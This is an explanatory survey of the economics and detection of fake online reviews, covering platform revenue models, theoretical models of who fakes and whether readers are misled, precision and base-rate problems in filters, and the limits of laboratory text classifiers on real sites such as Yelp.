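# Fake reviews and the economics of filtering synthetic content that readers like

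## How review platforms earn money and how detection is measured

A fake review is one that an interested party writes or pays for and presents as an independent customer's opinion. Either a person or a program may write the text. Some businesses hire companies to post fakes in bulk. Others ask friends and family, who may also leave bad reviews for competitors, as The Harvard Crimson reported from research at Harvard Business School. Fakes appear wherever people use strangers' opinions to decide how to spend money, including marketplaces such as Amazon, local directories such as Yelp and Google Maps, and Trustpilot, where customers rate companies.

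Economists and computer scientists have studied fake reviews for about twenty years. Their work is the longest record of how platforms treat deceptive content that users find persuasive. These platforms now also receive synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video generated mainly by an AI model, whether honest or deceptive.

A platform's main defence is a filter, which here means any process that removes, hides or demotes content the platform judges fake or synthetic. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews that broke its Maps policies and published more than 1 billion. How strict a platform wants its filter to be depends partly on how it earns money from reviews.

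### What a review does for a buyer

Online shoppers cannot try a product before buying it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that if sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, buyers will pay only for average quality, sellers of good products withdraw, and trade can collapse. Reviews ease this problem by letting buyers learn from earlier customers. They also give sellers a reason to behave well, because a bad sale reduces future business.

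Suppose a pair of headphones costs $45 and is worth $60 to a buyer if it works well and nothing if it does not. Half the models on sale work well, so without other information a pair is worth $30 to her on average, and she does not buy. Now suppose that 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones have high ratings. Then 82% of highly rated models are good, so a highly rated pair is worth $49 to her on average, and she buys it.

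If the makers of bad models then buy enough fake reviews to give half of those models high ratings, the share of good models among the highly rated ones drops to 64%, and the expected value of a highly rated model drops to about $39. A buyer unaware of the fakes still pays $45 and loses about $6 on average. If she knows about them, she stops buying, and the makers of good headphones lose her business too.

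Higher ratings increase restaurants' revenue, which gives small restaurants a strong reason to fake reviews. Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) combined Yelp ratings with restaurant revenues from Washington State's tax authority. Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating for display, so two restaurants with almost identical averages could show different ratings if they fell on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. Comparing such restaurants separates the effect of the displayed stars from the effect of the food. One extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%, and the effect came from independent restaurants.

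### Who pays the platform

Readers of reviews usually pay nothing. The money comes from sales, from advertisers or from the reviewed firms, and many platforms combine these.

Amazon is the largest example of the commission model. In 2025 it took in $172.2 billion from third-party seller services, which include commissions, fulfilment and shipping fees, and another $68.6 billion from advertising. By Amazon's count, outside sellers accounted for 61% of the units sold in the last quarter of that year. Digital Commerce 360 reported that revenue from seller services grew to $46.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and advertising revenue to $19.6 billion. A platform that charges commissions earns one on every sale, including sales that result from fake reviews, and economists have estimated that a platform can gain from some fakes.

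Yelp earned $1,392 million from advertising in 2025, about 95% of its revenue, and its advertisers are the kinds of local business that its users review. It had 509,000 paying advertising locations by the third quarter of 2026 (Yelp, 2026). Yelp earns no commission from a fake review. It sells advertisers the attention of people looking for a plumber or a restaurant, and it could lose that attention if those people stop believing the ratings. However, its filter can also hide favourable reviews of a business that advertises. Yelp addresses this conflict by leaving the choice of which reviews to recommend to automated software, whose decisions employees cannot override for an individual business.

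Trustpilot sells subscriptions to the companies that its users rate. It had 27,362 paying customers at the end of 2025 and revenue of $261.1 million for the year, according to its results statement, *Profitability ahead of expectations* (2026). Subscribers get tools for inviting reviews, analysing them and displaying their scores. This creates a conflict of interest, since a company with a poor score might hope that paying will improve it. In late 2025 the short-seller Grizzly Research, which stood to profit from a fall in Trustpilot's shares, accused it of "mafia-style extortion campaigns against non-paying businesses", according to AJ Bell's *Trustpilot predicts margin expansion as 2025 profit beats expectations*. Trustpilot rejects the allegations and says it applies the same rules to paying and non-paying firms.

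All these platforms have a reason to police fakes that individual sellers lack. Nosko and Tadelis used eBay data in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* to show that buyers may judge a whole platform by a single transaction. A seller who disappoints a customer therefore harms every other seller on the site but bears only a small part of the loss. The platform bears much more of it, though the loss comes later than the fee and is harder to see.

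### Deceptive and machine-written are different questions

Whether a review is deceptive depends on who is behind it and whether the experience happened, not on whether a machine wrote it. Public discussion often treats "fake" and "AI-generated" as one category, but a review can be either, both or neither, as the case of a single restaurant shows.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A diner describes the meal she paid for | The owner's cousin, who has never eaten there, awards five stars |
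| A machine wrote it | A diner gives a chatbot his notes on the meal and posts the text it produces | The owner has a chatbot write fifty reviews by diners who do not exist |

Much of the best-documented fraud involves fake reviews written by people. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck of the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that he and his colleagues collected data from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A perfect detector of machine-written text would not flag any review that these reviewers wrote themselves.

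Ireland's consumer watchdog has warned of websites that pose as local retailers and use AI-generated product images and fake video testimonials, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Trustpilot itself puts AI-generated summaries of reviews on company pages. These summaries are synthetic but are not fake reviews, although an accurate summary of fake reviews would still mislead readers.

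Platforms sometimes choose not to separate the question of whether a machine wrote a review from the question of whether the review is deceptive. Yelp forbids reviewers to use outside AI tools to write their reviews, even after a real visit, and its systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025. That total may include businesses inventing customers, honest diners who wanted help with their writing, and people whose own writing resembled a model's, so it is not a count of deceptive reviews. A blanket ban is simpler to state than a rule about honesty, but the platform still has to detect machine writing, and it loses some truthful reviews.

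### Three meanings of "readers prefer it"

The claim that readers like some fake or synthetic content can rest on quite different measurements.

One measure of how much people like content is the number of "helpful" votes or likes it receives on the platform, or, for a song, its listener ratings. Only people who saw the item can vote, so the total depends on where the platform displayed it. Interested parties can also buy votes, as they do reviews.

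A blind comparison removes some of these problems. Researchers show readers two or more texts without revealing who or what wrote them, and ask which is better. In several experiments, this blind preference has favoured machine-written text. It measures how much the wording appeals to readers, but someone who finds a restaurant review vivid and useful may feel differently on learning that its writer never ate the meal.

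Revenue depends most directly on behaviour, such as buying, clicking or watching to the end, but people may do these things without approving of what they see or even believing it. Amazon's purchase data don't show whether a buyer trusted the reviews. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that he could "almost guarantee" that the sellers of a row of near-identical white-noise machines on Amazon were all buying fake reviews, and that he often buys such products anyway, because they cost under $20 and little can go wrong.

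A filter cannot use any of these measurements as a sign of honesty when fakes are popular. Suppose that 10% of reviews are fake, and that 30% of genuine reviews and 30% of fakes collect many helpful votes. Fakes then make up 10% of the popular reviews too, so popularity does not help the filter identify them. If 40% of fakes collect many votes, because their writers are better at pleasing readers, fakes make up 13% of the popular reviews, and a filter that spared popular content would protect the most effective fakes. Popularity helps only where genuine reviews are more likely than fakes to be popular, but sellers who buy reviews are paying for text that readers will find convincing.

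### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

A filter can fail by missing fakes or by flagging genuine reviews, so a single score for "accuracy" hides too much. Researchers use three measures:

- Recall is the share of all fakes that the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fake.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the filter wrongly flags.

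Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, while the false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that are flagged, so a filter with a low false positive rate can still have low precision. The table shows the results for a filter with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate applied to 1,000,000 reviews, when 10% of them are fake and when 1% are.

| | 10% fake | 1% fake |
|---|---:|---:|
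| Fake reviews | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Genuine reviews flagged | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| All reviews flagged | 98,000 | 27,800 |
| Precision | 82% | 29% |

The filter is identical in both columns. When fakes are rare, though, even a small error rate among the huge number of genuine reviews produces more flags than the fakes do. If *p* is the share of fakes, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

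precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1% of reviews are fake, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18% to restore 82% precision. At the 2% rate, the filter's precision would be nearly 98% in a laboratory test with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. With 1% fakes, this filter classifies 97.8% of reviews correctly, while a filter that flags nothing classifies 99% correctly.

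Most filters give each review a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest reviews, so a platform has to decide which error matters more. Missed fakes harm buyers and rival sellers. A wrong flag silences a customer and can change a business's rating on platforms such as Yelp, which averages only the reviews that its software recommends.

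### Why nobody knows the true number of fakes

Calculating recall and the false positive rate requires a list of which reviews are fake, and no such list exists for any large platform. The people who arrange fake reviews have good reason to keep quiet about them. The platform has evidence that outsiders lack, such as account histories and IP addresses, but it still has to infer which reviewers were paid.

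Platforms' own figures count the reviews their filters removed. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Trustpilot reported removing 11% of reviews that year, up from 7% in 2024, after it introduced new detection models. Fakes may have become more common, or the filter may have become stricter or better, and the totals don't show which. A filter would remove 11% of reviews if 22% were fake and it caught half of them without removing any genuine ones, or if under 7% were fake and it caught 95% of them but also removed 5% of genuine reviews.

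Trustpilot also reports that software identified 91% of the 7.8 million reviews the company removed. This figure does not measure recall, because it excludes fakes that nobody removed. NewsIreland.EU made it sound like recall by describing automated systems as catching more than 90% of the fake feedback.

Researchers therefore work with stand-ins for the truth, each with its own bias.

Filtered reviews are the easiest to collect. Yelp separates out the reviews it does not recommend, 17% of the 2025 total, and a researcher can label these fake and the rest genuine. But Yelp also declines to recommend reviews that lack detail, which many honest customers write, and fakes that its software misses are labeled genuine. A detector trained on these labels learns to imitate Yelp's filter, and its score measures only how closely it matches the filter's decisions.

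Researchers can be certain that a review is fake if they commissioned it. They can pay people to write false reviews and test whether a detector flags them, or plant fakes on a live site. The British consumer organisation Which? invented a business, bought reviews from brokers and saw them appear on Google. Planting fakes measures recall directly, but only for those fakes. There are usually few of them, and writers hired for a study may not work like professionals whose pay depends on getting past the filter.

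Researchers can observe the trade in fake reviews directly, as Hollenbeck's group did on Facebook. This captures real sellers with real motives. It shows which products' sellers solicited fake reviews, but often not which reviews they obtained that way. It also misses sellers who use more private channels, so sellers of products outside the sample may have solicited fake reviews too.

Researchers can look for evidence of faking without a list of known fakes by comparing unverified reviews with verified ones, which the platform has tied to a confirmed purchase or experience. If a hotel has far more five-star reviews on a site open to anyone than on one that accepts only paying guests, faking is a plausible cause, because it costs more on the second site. The two sites may also attract different travellers, so researchers have to rule out that explanation. Verification makes faking more expensive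 but doesn't prevent it. A seller can have the reviewer buy the product and refund the price afterwards, and the platform will mark the review as verified.

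## 2006 to 2016: who posts fake reviews, and whether they must mislead

Economists began to model fake reviews before they had good data on them. In 2006, they used models to study which sellers would pay for fakes and whether buyers who expected fakes would still make worse choices. Over the next ten years, researchers studying hotels and restaurants reached fairly consistent conclusions about who posts fakes. Whether fakes mislead readers turned out to depend heavily on what readers know about them.

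### Why sellers fake when readers expect it

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, modelled firms that pay to post anonymous praise of their own products. Readers cannot tell which messages are fake, but they are rational in the sense that they know how much each kind of firm has reason to fake and lower their estimates to match.

This discounting does not stop hotels from posting fake reviews. Suppose readers expect hotels to inflate their ratings by 0.4 stars, so they treat a displayed 4.2 as a 3.8. If a hotel that deserves a 3.8 posts no fakes, readers treat it as a 3.4. It therefore buys fakes so that readers will treat it as a 3.8, and its competitors do the same.

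*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* calls this a "rat race". In a broad class of markets where honest reviews are precise enough, firms of every quality would earn more and society would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. Filters reduce the waste by making fakes more expensive. As honest users post more, firms gain more from such filters than consumers do, presumably because consumers already have plenty of honest information.

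Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, worked out a simple version with two competing hotels. Each can post fake praise for itself and fake complaints about the other. The amount of fake praise that maximises a hotel's profit is

*e* = *p* / (2*δt*),

where *p* is the price of a room, *δ* measures the damage to the hotel if someone exposes it, and *t* measures how reluctant customers are to switch between the two hotels. The formula for fake complaints has the same form, with a separate penalty. Hotels therefore fake more when a room sells for more or a rival is a close substitute, and less when exposure would hurt them more.

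Customers in this model correct exactly for the fake reviews, so they choose the same hotels as they would without them, but the hotels still spend money on faking. Neither the hotels nor the customers know the true quality of either hotel, so the amount of faking reveals nothing about it.

### When fakes make a rating more informative

If firms know their own quality, the amount they fake can help readers judge it. Suppose two products deserve 3 and 4 stars. If the better firm's fakes add 0.5 stars and the worse firm's add 0.1, the gap between their ratings grows from 1 star to 1.4. Honest reviews vary by chance, so the larger gap makes it easier for a reader who knows this pattern to tell the products apart. If the worse firm adds 0.5 and the better one 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.6 and the products become harder to tell apart.

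Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, give a formula for this effect. Let a firm of quality *θ* inflate its rating by *αθ* + *γ*. Readers can subtract the constant *γ*, so only *α*, the rate at which faking rises with quality, matters for information. The share of the variation in quality that the rating reveals is

(1 + *α*)² / [(1 + *α*)² + *σ*²(noise)/*σ*²(quality)],

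where the two *σ*² terms are the variances of the random noise in reviews and of quality. If the variances are equal, a rating without fakes reveals 50% of the variation. With *α* = 0.4 it reveals 66%, and with *α* = −0.4 only 26%.

Dellarocas found that better firms fake more if a firm's profit, after the cost of faking, is "supermodular" in quality and manipulation. Roughly, this means that an additional fake is worth more to a firm with a better product. If it is worth more to a firm with a worse product, worse firms fake more and the forum becomes less informative.

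Both conditions are plausible. In Yasui and Yoshimoto's model, a higher reputation lets a firm both raise its price and sell more units. A good firm already expects to sell more, so the same boost in reputation brings it more profit. But ratings stop at five stars. A product with an honest average of 4.8 has little room to rise, so the seller of a 3.5-star product has more to gain.

*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) finds the opposite of Dellarocas's favourable case. Makers of inferior products spend more on fakes, and consumers choose worse products as a result, though the harm is smaller when more unbiased consumers post. Fakes can therefore do harm even when readers are rational, because readers can correct for average inflation but can't tell how products differ once fakes have blurred the difference.

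### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Mayzlin and colleagues studied who posts fake reviews without trying to identify individual fakes. In October 2011 they collected TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large US cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a fake review cost far more to post on Expedia.

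The same hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. That gap is poor evidence about fake reviews, because the two sites may attract different travellers. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap differed for hotels that had more reason to post fake reviews, or whose neighbouring hotels had more reason to.

Their predictions were based on how much an owner could lose if caught. A fake review of one hotel helps only that hotel, but if TripAdvisor discovers it, the owner's other hotels can suffer too. After it emerged that an executive at Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group had solicited favourable reviews for one hotel, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of others in the group. An owner with one hotel has less to lose and keeps all the profit. They therefore predicted that owners of single hotels would post more fake reviews than companies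 with many, and independent hotels more than members of a chain.

The data showed the expected pattern. When no nearby hotel belonged to a large owner, a hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, minus its share on Expedia, was 4.7 percentage points higher if it was within half a kilometre of an independent hotel than if it was isolated. For a hotel with the average 120 TripAdvisor reviews, this means about six more negative reviews than the usual 30. If a neighbour had a large owner, the 4.7-point difference was 2.5 points smaller.

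A hotel's own circumstances mattered for its favourable reviews. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 37.

The evidence that hotels fake bad reviews of their neighbours is stronger than the evidence that they fake good reviews of themselves. TripAdvisor users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any faking. Controlling for hotel type, age and location cut the estimated effects on five-star reviews by about half, so unmeasured traits might account for some of the rest. When the researchers also allowed for differences between the two sites' users in how much they like each of the ten largest chains, the effect of independence on five-star reviews was no longer statistically significant.

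The results for negative reviews held up much better under these checks. TripAdvisor users in particular also have no obvious reason to dislike a hotel because a small company owns the one next door, and travellers usually cannot tell who owns a hotel. One company in the sample, Archon Hospitality, owned 41 hotels under names such as Hyatt, Hampton Inn and Fairfield Inn.

The study measures differences between hotels, so it doesn't give the total number of fakes on TripAdvisor. If every hotel posted five fakes, the method would not detect any of them. The study does show that a platform gets fewer reviews when it requires a booking. Expedia, which has this requirement, had only 42 reviews per hotel, about a third as many as TripAdvisor.

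### Boston restaurants and Yelp's filter

Luca and Zervas, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), used a more direct but less certain measure. They used the reviews of Boston-area restaurants that Yelp's software had filtered as a proxy for fakes. Yelp had filtered about 16% of the reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest, both positive and negative. Filtered reviews also became more common over time, but, as with Trustpilot's removals, that does not prove that fraud grew.

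Restaurants with weak reputations, due to few reviews or recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews. Chains had fewer of them. A chain has less to gain from a better rating because diners already know the brand. This explanation fits Luca's earlier finding that Yelp stars raise the revenue of independent restaurants. Restaurants that faced more competition received more suspicious unfavourable reviews.

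The filter can create such patterns by itself. Suppose that it hides 40% of reviews from people who have posted only once and 5% of all others, and that two restaurants have no fake reviews. If one-time reviewers write 10% of the reviews of an old restaurant, the filter hides 8.5% of its reviews. If they write 40% of the reviews of a new one, the filter hides 19%. A researcher who took filtered reviews for fakes would conclude that the new restaurant's share of fake reviews is more than twice the old one's.

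Skilled fakes create the opposite error. If large businesses hire professionals whose reviews pass the filter, those businesses look honest in the data, and the ones that appear to fake most may just be the worst at hiding it. These errors would matter less if they were equally common for all restaurants, but they may not be, because a new restaurant attracts different reviewers from an established chain.

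Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. This evidence does not rely on the software's judgement of a review, and it supported their main results. However, a sting only catches businesses that look for strangers to write reviews, so it misses owners who ask friends or relatives.

In the hotel study, Mayzlin and colleagues used no filter, but they also found more signs of faking among independent businesses and more suspicious attacks where rivals were close. The agreement between the two studies is more persuasive than either measure alone. Later researchers directly observed the purchase of reviews.

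### Low reputation is not low quality

In the Boston results, restaurants with weak reputations faked more reviews. This doesn't settle the disagreement between the 2006 models, because a good restaurant can have a weak reputation if it is new or has had a few unlucky reviews.

*Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2021) models a seller whose reputation changes over time and who obtains fake reviews by refunding buyers who praise the product. A seller with a better reputation charges a higher price and has to refund more for each fake, so sellers fake more when their reputation is low. At any given reputation, though, sellers with better products fake more, which Yasui attributes to what they save on later fakes.

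In Yasui's simulation, better products had fewer fake reviews overall because they usually had better reputations, but among products with the same reputation, the better ones had more. A study that uses star ratings to measure quality could therefore find that bad sellers post the most fake reviews when the reverse is true. The Boston data fit Yasui's model, but they would also fit one in which bad restaurants do most of the faking.

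In Yasui's model, a stricter filter generally reduces the number of fakes and the bias among credulous readers, but it can make the rating less informative for rational readers, because it removes a signal that better sellers send more strongly. Sellers buy fakes when their reputation falls and stop when it recovers, which makes ratings move faster than they otherwise would. The model therefore implies that a platform should give older reviews more weight than it would without fakes.

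### Fakes that imitate honest reviews

The models so far treat faking as a quantity added to an average rating. "Cheap-talk" models instead predict what a faker would write in a single review. In these models, any message costs the same to send and the reader cannot check it.

In 2021, Glazer, Herrera and Perry published a model of fake reviews in which every reader is wary. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) added naive readers, who believe whatever a review says. In Knapp's model, honest reviewers report the product's true quality, while fake reviewers, who know nothing about the product, write whatever is most likely to make a reader buy it.

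Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, 20% of reviewers are fake, and all readers are wary. If every fake reviewer gave 100, readers would learn to ignore that score, and a faker would do better with 95. Fakers keep adjusting until they are spread across scores from 69 to 100, all of which work equally well. Fakes are more common towards the top of this range, making up about 36% of the reviews that give 80 and 62% of those that give 100. Readers treat every score in the range as a 69, so an honest 95 helps a seller no more than an honest 70.

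If half of the readers are naive, the fake scores move up to between 80 and 100. A naive reader believes both an 80 and a 100, while a wary reader believes the 80 but treats the 100 as a 60. Averaged over both groups, every score from 80 to 100 is equally persuasive. Fakers therefore have a reason to vary their scores and blend in with honest reviewers, even though an extreme score would work best on naive readers.

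When a government or platform warns people about fakes, readers who become wary make better decisions. Those who remain naive also benefit, because fakers choose more moderate scores to persuade the growing number of wary readers. In the example, the average fake score falls from about 95 to 90 as the last naive readers become wary. But readers who were already wary are worse off, because the fakes now overlap with more of the honest reviews.

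The benefit to naive readers depends on readers not knowing whether a given reviewer is biased. Knapp contrasts this result with a 2007 model by Kartik and colleagues, in which every sender is biased and wary readers know exactly how to correct for it. In that model, warnings lead senders to exaggerate more, and the remaining naive readers do worse. Platform reviews are closer to Knapp's assumption, since some are honest and readers do not know which.

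Fake reviews can also change what honest people write. Knapp finds that honest reviewers understate the quality of excellent products if they care about helping readers and understand that very high scores look suspicious. Understating is worthwhile even when few readers are wary, because the gain to wary readers from a more credible review outweighs the harm to naive ones. In Glazer, Herrera and Perry's model, where no reader is naive, honest reviewers have no reason to misstate quality.

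### Which results need rational readers

Yasui and Yoshimoto modeled a market in which two or more firms sell competing products, and each firm knows only its own quality when it decides how much to fake. They solved the model both with rational readers and with naive ones, who know that reviews are noisy but do not suspect fakes.

| | Rational readers | Naive readers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that fake more | Those with better products | Those with better products |
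| Effect of a rival's faking on a firm's own | None | The firm fakes less |
| Effect of closer competition | Fewer fakes | Can lead to more fakes |
| Average prices and sales | Same as without fakes | Distorted |
| Buyers' welfare | Higher than without fakes | Lower than without fakes |
| Effect on buyers of making fakes costlier | A very slight loss | A gain |

Some of these results, including the losses to naive buyers, come from numerical examples and might not hold for every market. In this model, firms post fake reviews whether or not readers are rational, and better firms post more of them in both cases. But the claim that buyers gain from fakes does not hold when readers are naive. Naive readers also get a more informative rating, but they overestimate the products and buy too many of them, and in the examples this harm outweighs the benefit of the better information. If noise and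 quality vary equally, a naive reader who sees ratings inflated by an average of 0.4 stars overestimates quality by 0.2 stars.

A rational reader in these models must know how much firms fake on average and how their faking varies with quality. *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020) also has readers combine reviews with what a firm's price reveals. Few shoppers could do this. Someone who underestimates the number of fakes will overpay for bad products, and someone who overestimates it will pass over good ones. *Misinformation and Mistrust* measured both kinds of loss on Amazon. The possibility that fakes inform readers is therefore a weak argument for a lenient filter, since it requires both that better firms fake more and that readers correct for the faking accurately.

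In these models, a stricter policy also doesn't always reduce faking by every firm. Nian, Qiu and colleagues found in *Manipulation for Competition* that a higher cost of manipulation makes high-quality manufacturers fake less but can make a low-quality competitor fake more.

In most of these models, chance determines each firm's quality, and fakes affect only what buyers believe about it. Real sellers can also decide to offer worse products if reviews no longer reward good ones. *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, by Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues, studied this in a laboratory with 144 participants. Each market had three sellers, who chose their quality and price in every round, and three buyers, who saw the prices and a good or bad review based on each seller's previous choice of quality. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reviews, which participants could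 not fake.

Inaccurate reviews reduced sales, quality and total gains from trade. Markets where most reviews were good regardless of what the seller did, as happens when sellers buy praise, performed better than markets where most were bad. But when the researchers made reviews accurate for the last 45 of the 90 rounds, trust did not appear to recover in the markets that had started with too much praise.

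## 2011 to 2023: text detectors that worked in the laboratory and failed on real sites

While economists compared hotels and restaurants, computer scientists tried to recognise individual fakes by their wording. By 2011 their programs did this far better than people, at least on fakes that researchers had commissioned. A program trained on those fakes did little better than guessing when other researchers applied it to Yelp's filtered reviews. A similar problem arose from 2017, when researchers began using neural networks to write the test reviews.

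### How a classifier learns from words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. To build one for fake reviews, researchers need examples already labelled fake or genuine. The program turns each review into a list of numbers, usually counts of its words and of pairs of neighbouring words. Pairs preserve some context, which helps the program distinguish "clean" from "not clean".

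The simplest classifiers give each word or pair a weight and add the weights up. If *x* is the list of counts, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

*w* · *x* + *b*,

and the program flags the review if the score is above zero. Suppose that "husband" has a weight of 0.8, "luxury" 0.6, "bathroom" −0.7 and "small" −0.5, and that *b* is zero. A review that uses "husband", "luxury" and "bathroom" once each scores 0.7, so the program flags it. A review with "luxury", "small" and "bathroom" scores −0.6 and passes. Training means searching for the weights that best separate the labelled fakes from the labelled genuine reviews.

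With thousands of words and only a few hundred reviews, some weights will reflect coincidences. If the only three reviews that mention an umbrella happen to be fake, the program will count the word as a sign of fraud. Researchers therefore leave some labelled reviews out of training and measure accuracy on them. This tests whether the patterns hold for new reviews from the same source, but fakes from another source may have quite different patterns.

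### Commissioned hotel reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) commissioned fake reviews so that they could be certain those reviews were fake. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar each to write a positive review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The instructions asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic customer review. For comparison, they took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, of similar length. They excluded reviews by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to post fakes, but could not be sure that the remaining reviews were honest.

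Each classifier was trained on the reviews of 16 hotels and tested on those of the other four, and this was repeated until every hotel had been used for testing. A classifier that counted single words was right 88.4% of the time. The best one, which also used word pairs and psychological categories of words, reached 89.8%.

Three students judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Only the best student's result was statistically distinguishable from guessing. The students took most of the reviews to be genuine and caught between 19% and 36% of the fakes.

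The students seem to have missed cues that the classifier used. People who had never stayed at the hotel wrote more about things they could imagine, such as a husband, a vacation or a business trip. The TripAdvisor reviewers more often mentioned the bathroom, the floor, the location and whether something was small. The fakes also used "I" more, although earlier studies had found that liars use it less. Ott and colleagues suggested that the fake reviewers stressed their own presence to seem credible, and concluded that the signs of deception depend on the situation and the motive. If so, the signs they found might apply only to people paid a dollar to write a fake review on Mechanical Turk.

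Better language technology did not improve much on this result. In 2012, Feng and colleagues added information about sentence structure and reported 91.2% on the hotel reviews. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) reached 90.5% with BERT, a neural network that represents each word in its context.

### The same method on Yelp

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, repeated the method on Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. They treated the reviews that Yelp had filtered out as fake and the rest as genuine. They first tested their program on the commissioned reviews, where it scored 88.8%, almost the same as the original program. On favourable Yelp reviews, again with equal numbers of fake and genuine ones, its best scores were 67.6% for hotels and 68.5% for restaurants.

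They then trained the program on the commissioned fakes and tested it on Yelp's filtered hotel reviews. Accuracy dropped to 53–55%, and the program caught only about a third of the filtered reviews. The researchers had considered having a website buy fakes to train its filter, but the site would have gained almost nothing.

Detection is also harder on real sites because fakes are the minority. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews in this sample, and when Mukherjee and colleagues kept that proportion, the program's F-score was only about 32%. The F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. Even a classifier that kept its laboratory accuracy of 89.8% on both fake and genuine reviews would have a precision of 59% if 14% of reviews were fake.

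### Why the crowd workers were easy to catch

The drop in accuracy may have occurred because Yelp's fakers write more like honest customers than the Mechanical Turk workers did, or because many of the reviews that Yelp filters are honest.

Mukherjee and colleagues favoured the first explanation and compared vocabularies to test it. Let *F*(*i*) be the share of all words in the fakes that are word *i*, *N*(*i*) its share in the genuine reviews, and *M*(*i*) the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence,

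½ Σ *F*(*i*) log₂[*F*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)] + ½ Σ *N*(*i*) log₂[*N*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)],

is 0 if the two groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. It was 0.274 for the commissioned reviews but 0.125 for favourable Yelp hotel reviews and 0.105 for favourable restaurant reviews. The filtered reviews used most words about as often as other reviews did, but overused a few, such as "us", "feel", "nice" and "deal".

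The difference makes sense given what each group of writers had to do to succeed. Mechanical Turk workers earned their dollar unless the researchers rejected the text as plagiarised, unintelligible, too short or otherwise plainly inadequate. A restaurant owner who posts a fake review gains only if it stays up and persuades people. The owner also knows the menu and can read hundreds of genuine reviews before writing the fake.

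However, filtered and unfiltered reviews would also have similar wording if Yelp's filter had caught many honest people. Suppose that half of the filtered reviews were honest and all of the unfiltered ones were. In a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect detector of fakes would score only 75%, because passing the honest reviews that Yelp had filtered would count as an error. Compared with that maximum, a score of 68% looks less like a failure.

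The researchers' main evidence that Yelp's labels were reliable came from how the reviewers behaved. They measured the most reviews a person had posted in one day, the share that were favourable, their average length, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar the person's reviews were to each other. Three-quarters of the people with filtered reviews had posted at least six in one day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. These five measures alone predicted Yelp's decisions with about 83% accuracy. Adding word pairs raised this to 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants.

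This argument is partly circular, although the behaviour does look suspicious. If Yelp's software uses behaviour, as the researchers suspected, behaviour will predict its decisions whether or not the filtered reviews are fake. The 83% figure is therefore better evidence of how Yelp's filter works than of how many fakes behaviour can catch. Behaviour still has a practical advantage over wording, because a faker can rephrase a review in a minute but needs much longer to build a convincing account history.

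### Useful reviews of meals that nobody ate

Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, replaced paid writers with a recurrent neural network that generated five-star restaurant reviews one character at a time. Earlier research had put the price of a human-written fake on Yelp at $1 to $10, and sellers on one internet forum asked almost $20 on average. A network would remove that cost, and an attacker could space out its reviews to avoid the sudden bursts that expose hired writers.

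The researchers collected 600 survey responses on Mechanical Turk. Each respondent read 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them machine-written, and marked those that seemed fake. At the network's most convincing setting, readers caught 16.2% of its reviews. Most of the reviews they marked as fake were genuine.

In a second round of 400 responses, readers also rated the usefulness of each review they believed to be genuine, on a scale from 1 to 5. The network's reviews averaged 3.15 and the real Yelp reviews 3.28. The comparison leaves out the machine-written reviews that readers caught, which they might have rated lower.

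This was an early sign that readers can approve of reviews that are not authentic. One of the network's reviews praised the garlic sauce at a New York buffet, though the network could not taste the sauce or judge whether it was good. Readers could not check the reviews against the food, so they were rating how informative the reviews sounded.

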